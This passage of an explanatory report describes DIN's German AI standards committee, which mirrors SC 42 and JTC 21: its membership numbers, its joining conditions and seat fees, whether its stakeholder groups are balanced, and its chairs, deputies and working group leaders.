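The committee's workload grew at about the same rate as its number of experts. In mid-2019, the committee had 36 experts for SC 42's 15 projects, or 2.4 per project. In 2023, it had 111 experts for the 42 documents at SC 42 and JTC 21, or 2.6 per document.

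DIN expected the committee to gain members in 2024, but its annual report for 2025 doesn't include a headcount for the committee. The report thanks more than 900 people for their work in NIA as a whole, compared with more than 600 two years earlier. The AI committee may account for some of that increase.

### German participants in SC 42

Gabler also listed how many Germans took part in SC 42 and its groups in May 2019. She called them all delegates, although those in working groups are, strictly speaking, experts.

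| SC 42 body | German participants, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| SC 42 itself | 12 |
| WG 1, foundational standards | 17 |
| WG 2, big data | 5 |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | 10 |
| WG 4, use cases and applications | 7 |
| WG 5, computational approaches | 11 (expected) |
| JWG 1, governance implications of AI | 9 |
| AHG 1, dissemination and outreach | 5 |

These add up to 76 places, for a committee of 36 members. If all the participants were committee members, each member held about two places on average. Two further ad hoc groups were so new that DIN was still arranging who would join them.

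WG 1, whose terminology project had a German editor, attracted the most Germans. Germany led JWG 1 in 2019, and by May 2023 it led the ad hoc group that maintains contact with SC 27, the subcommittee for IT security.

### How to join

Anyone may apply to join, including people who don't work for a DIN member. Applicants contact the DIN employee who administers the committee (Amelie Buss, as of December 2025). They may be able to attend one or two meetings as guests before the committee decides whether to admit them.

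DIN sets four conditions for new members:

- They accept the rules of standards work, which includes assigning rights of use in their contributions to DIN.
- The organisation that sends them authorises them to take part.
- They contribute to the costs.
- They use DIN's electronic working tools, such as its document server, according to the rules for those tools.

The second condition means members normally represent an organisation on the committee. An engineer at a car maker, for example, needs their employer's approval as well as an interest in AI.

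### What does a seat cost?

According to NIA's annual report for 2025, members pay 1,350 euros per seat in 2026 plus 7 per cent VAT, which comes to 1,444.50 euros.

But DIN's current fee table has a single rate of 1,350 euros for one or two seats held by the same expert. The annual report's wording seems to be left over from an older system, since the report for 2023 contains the same sentence with a fee of 1,200 euros. DIN introduced the new system, called FINA25, on 1 January 2025, according to DIN's NIA newsletter, *NIA Aktuell* (2024).

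A seat in a working group counts separately. Slides by DIN (2024) list joint committees and working groups among the bodies whose seats are chargeable. Someone who sits on the joint AI committee and one of its working groups has two seats and pays the basic fee. Joining a second working group brings the total to three seats and moves the person up a level. At 2025 prices, this doubled the fee from 1,320 to 2,640 euros before VAT, according to a short guide by DIN (2024). The higher level covers up to five seats, which is enough for the joint committee and all four active working groups. Seats on DIN's other internal standards committees also count towards the total.

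The change suits the committee's new structure, in which members need a seat in at least one working group to influence a draft. Under the 2023 rules, a seat on the joint committee and another in a working group would have cost 2,400 euros before VAT. In 2026, both seats together cost 1,350 euros.

DIN charges a fee for each expert and doesn't offer a company-wide rate, so a company that sends two people pays twice. A separate rate applies to one expert from a DIN member company with up to 2,000 employees.

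Some participants pay nothing:

- **Public sector:** DIN's contractual arrangements with the federal government exempt public authorities, university professors and staff of public research institutions.
- **Guests:** People who are applying for membership don't pay until the committee admits them.
- **Experts from another standards committee:** DIN doesn't charge members whom another standards committee has authorised. This probably includes the experts DKE sends to the AI committee.

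Leading a working group or giving up the right to vote doesn't exempt a member from the participation fee. DIN doesn't charge extra for an appointment to a European or international body, because it already charges for the seat on the German mirror committee.

### Is the membership balanced?

Each NIA committee chooses its own members, but it must ensure that all interested parties are represented in balance. In 2019, Gabler listed six groups on the AI committee:

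- business
- science and research
- occupational safety
- the public sector
- consumer protection
- users of standards

This shows that the committee covered a wide range of interests, but not that it was balanced. Gabler didn't give the size of each group, so the 36 experts in 2019 could have included 6 from each group, or 31 from business and 1 from each of the others. Höhndorf's figure for 2022 and DIN's for 2023 aren't broken down by group either.

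The published figures also count people, so a company with several experts appears several times. They don't separate voting members from non-voting ones or show who attends meetings or writes comments. They can't confirm a business majority, though one would be unsurprising, since companies have products that the standards affect and can pay staff to work on the standards.

DIN's consumer council, the DIN-Verbraucherrat, represents private consumers in standards work and was already taking part in the AI committee by June 2023. That month, it invited people interested in AI to join a new expert group (DIN-Verbraucherrat, 2023). It wanted a broader range of expertise and more participation from civil society because AI standards covered so many subjects.

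The new group was to follow European AI standards, prepare positions and submit comments through the council or ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work. The council planned the group's first meetings for the third quarter of 2023. The group gave civil society organisations a way to contribute without a seat on the AI committee, which could help those that can't spare someone for regular meetings.

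The council was mainly concerned about the AI Act. The Commission had just requested ten standards to support it. Some would cover human oversight and the information that users of AI systems receive, both of which clearly matter to consumers.

The council's letter suggests that a group can have a seat on the AI committee and still lack the people to use it well. With so many documents under way, one or two consumer representatives could not have followed all of them closely. The council didn't accuse the committee of breaking the balance rule.

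The rule against overruling a united stakeholder group gives consumer representatives some protection, even if business has far more members. But a veto is little help in drafting the text, because drafting takes time and technical knowledge.

Companies also had influence at the level above the committee. In 2023, contributions from a supporters' circle paid for about a third of NIA's direct costs. Eight members of the circle sat on the steering committee, which allocates NIA's resources. Most of the supporters listed that year were companies, such as IBM, Microsoft and Siemens, but the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) was also a supporter. The annual report for 2025 no longer lists the circle among NIA's steering bodies.

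### Chairs, deputies and working group leaders

The members elect an outside expert as chair. DIN's rules require every working committee to have a chair, and a long vacancy can put a committee at risk of dissolution. At the end of 2023, NIA dissolved three committees that had been without a chair for at least four years and had between two and six members. Germany became only an observer in the international subcommittees that these committees had mirrored.

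The AI committee has had no such difficulty in the years for which its officers are known:

| Role | Annual report for 2023 | Annual report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Tarek Besold | Peter Deussen |
| Deputy chairs | Peter Deussen, Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer, Wei Wei | Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer, Wei Wei |
| AK 01, AI quality and testing | Daniel Loevenich | None listed |
| AK 02, foundational standards and conformity | Not yet founded | Wei Wei |
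| AK 03, data | Not yet founded | Martin Saerbeck |
| AK 04, trustworthiness | Not yet founded | Lukas Höhndorf |
| AK 05, applications | Not yet founded | Stefan Arntzen, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug |

#### Tarek Besold

Höhndorf's slides from May 2023 also name Besold as chair, a post he had probably held for some time by then. 1E9's undated speaker profile, *Tarek R. Besold, CTO, neurocat GmbH*, describes him as both chair of DIN's AI committee and chief technology officer of neurocat, a company that tests the quality of AI systems. He was still with neurocat in May 2021, when *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Elmas, 2021) listed him on the steering group for the German AI roadmap.

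The profile therefore suggests that Besold was chair by about 2021, though its date is uncertain. The members planned to elect a chair at the founding meeting in January 2018, but the profile doesn't show whether that was Besold. The annual report for 2023 doesn't give his employer.

#### Peter Deussen

Deussen was one of Besold's four deputies before succeeding him as chair between the annual reports for 2023 and 2025. The other three deputies stayed in their posts.

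He also chairs NIA's committee for cloud computing and distributed platforms. The 2023 report lists him in that role, with Microsoft Deutschland as his employer. The 2025 report names him as chair of both committees but doesn't include employers, so it doesn't confirm that he was still at Microsoft when he led the AI committee.

Holding both posts could make coordination easier, because AI systems often run on cloud platforms and depend on large amounts of data. In December 2025, the cloud committee also took over the work of NIA's data management committee.

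#### The deputies

Two of the three deputies in 2025 also led working groups, which discuss the drafts. Wei Wei led the work on foundational standards and conformity, and Höhndorf led the work on trustworthiness. Wei Wei was also deputy chair of NIA's committee for the Internet of Things.

In May 2023, Höhndorf was programme manager for AI conformity assessment at IABG, a German engineering and testing company. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets set requirements, so his job was closely related to the committee's work.

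#### The chair of JTC 21 is a separate post

Besold is easy to confuse with Sebastian Hallensleben because both chaired AI standards committees in May 2023. Besold chaired the German committee, and Hallensleben chaired JTC 21, the European committee it mirrors.
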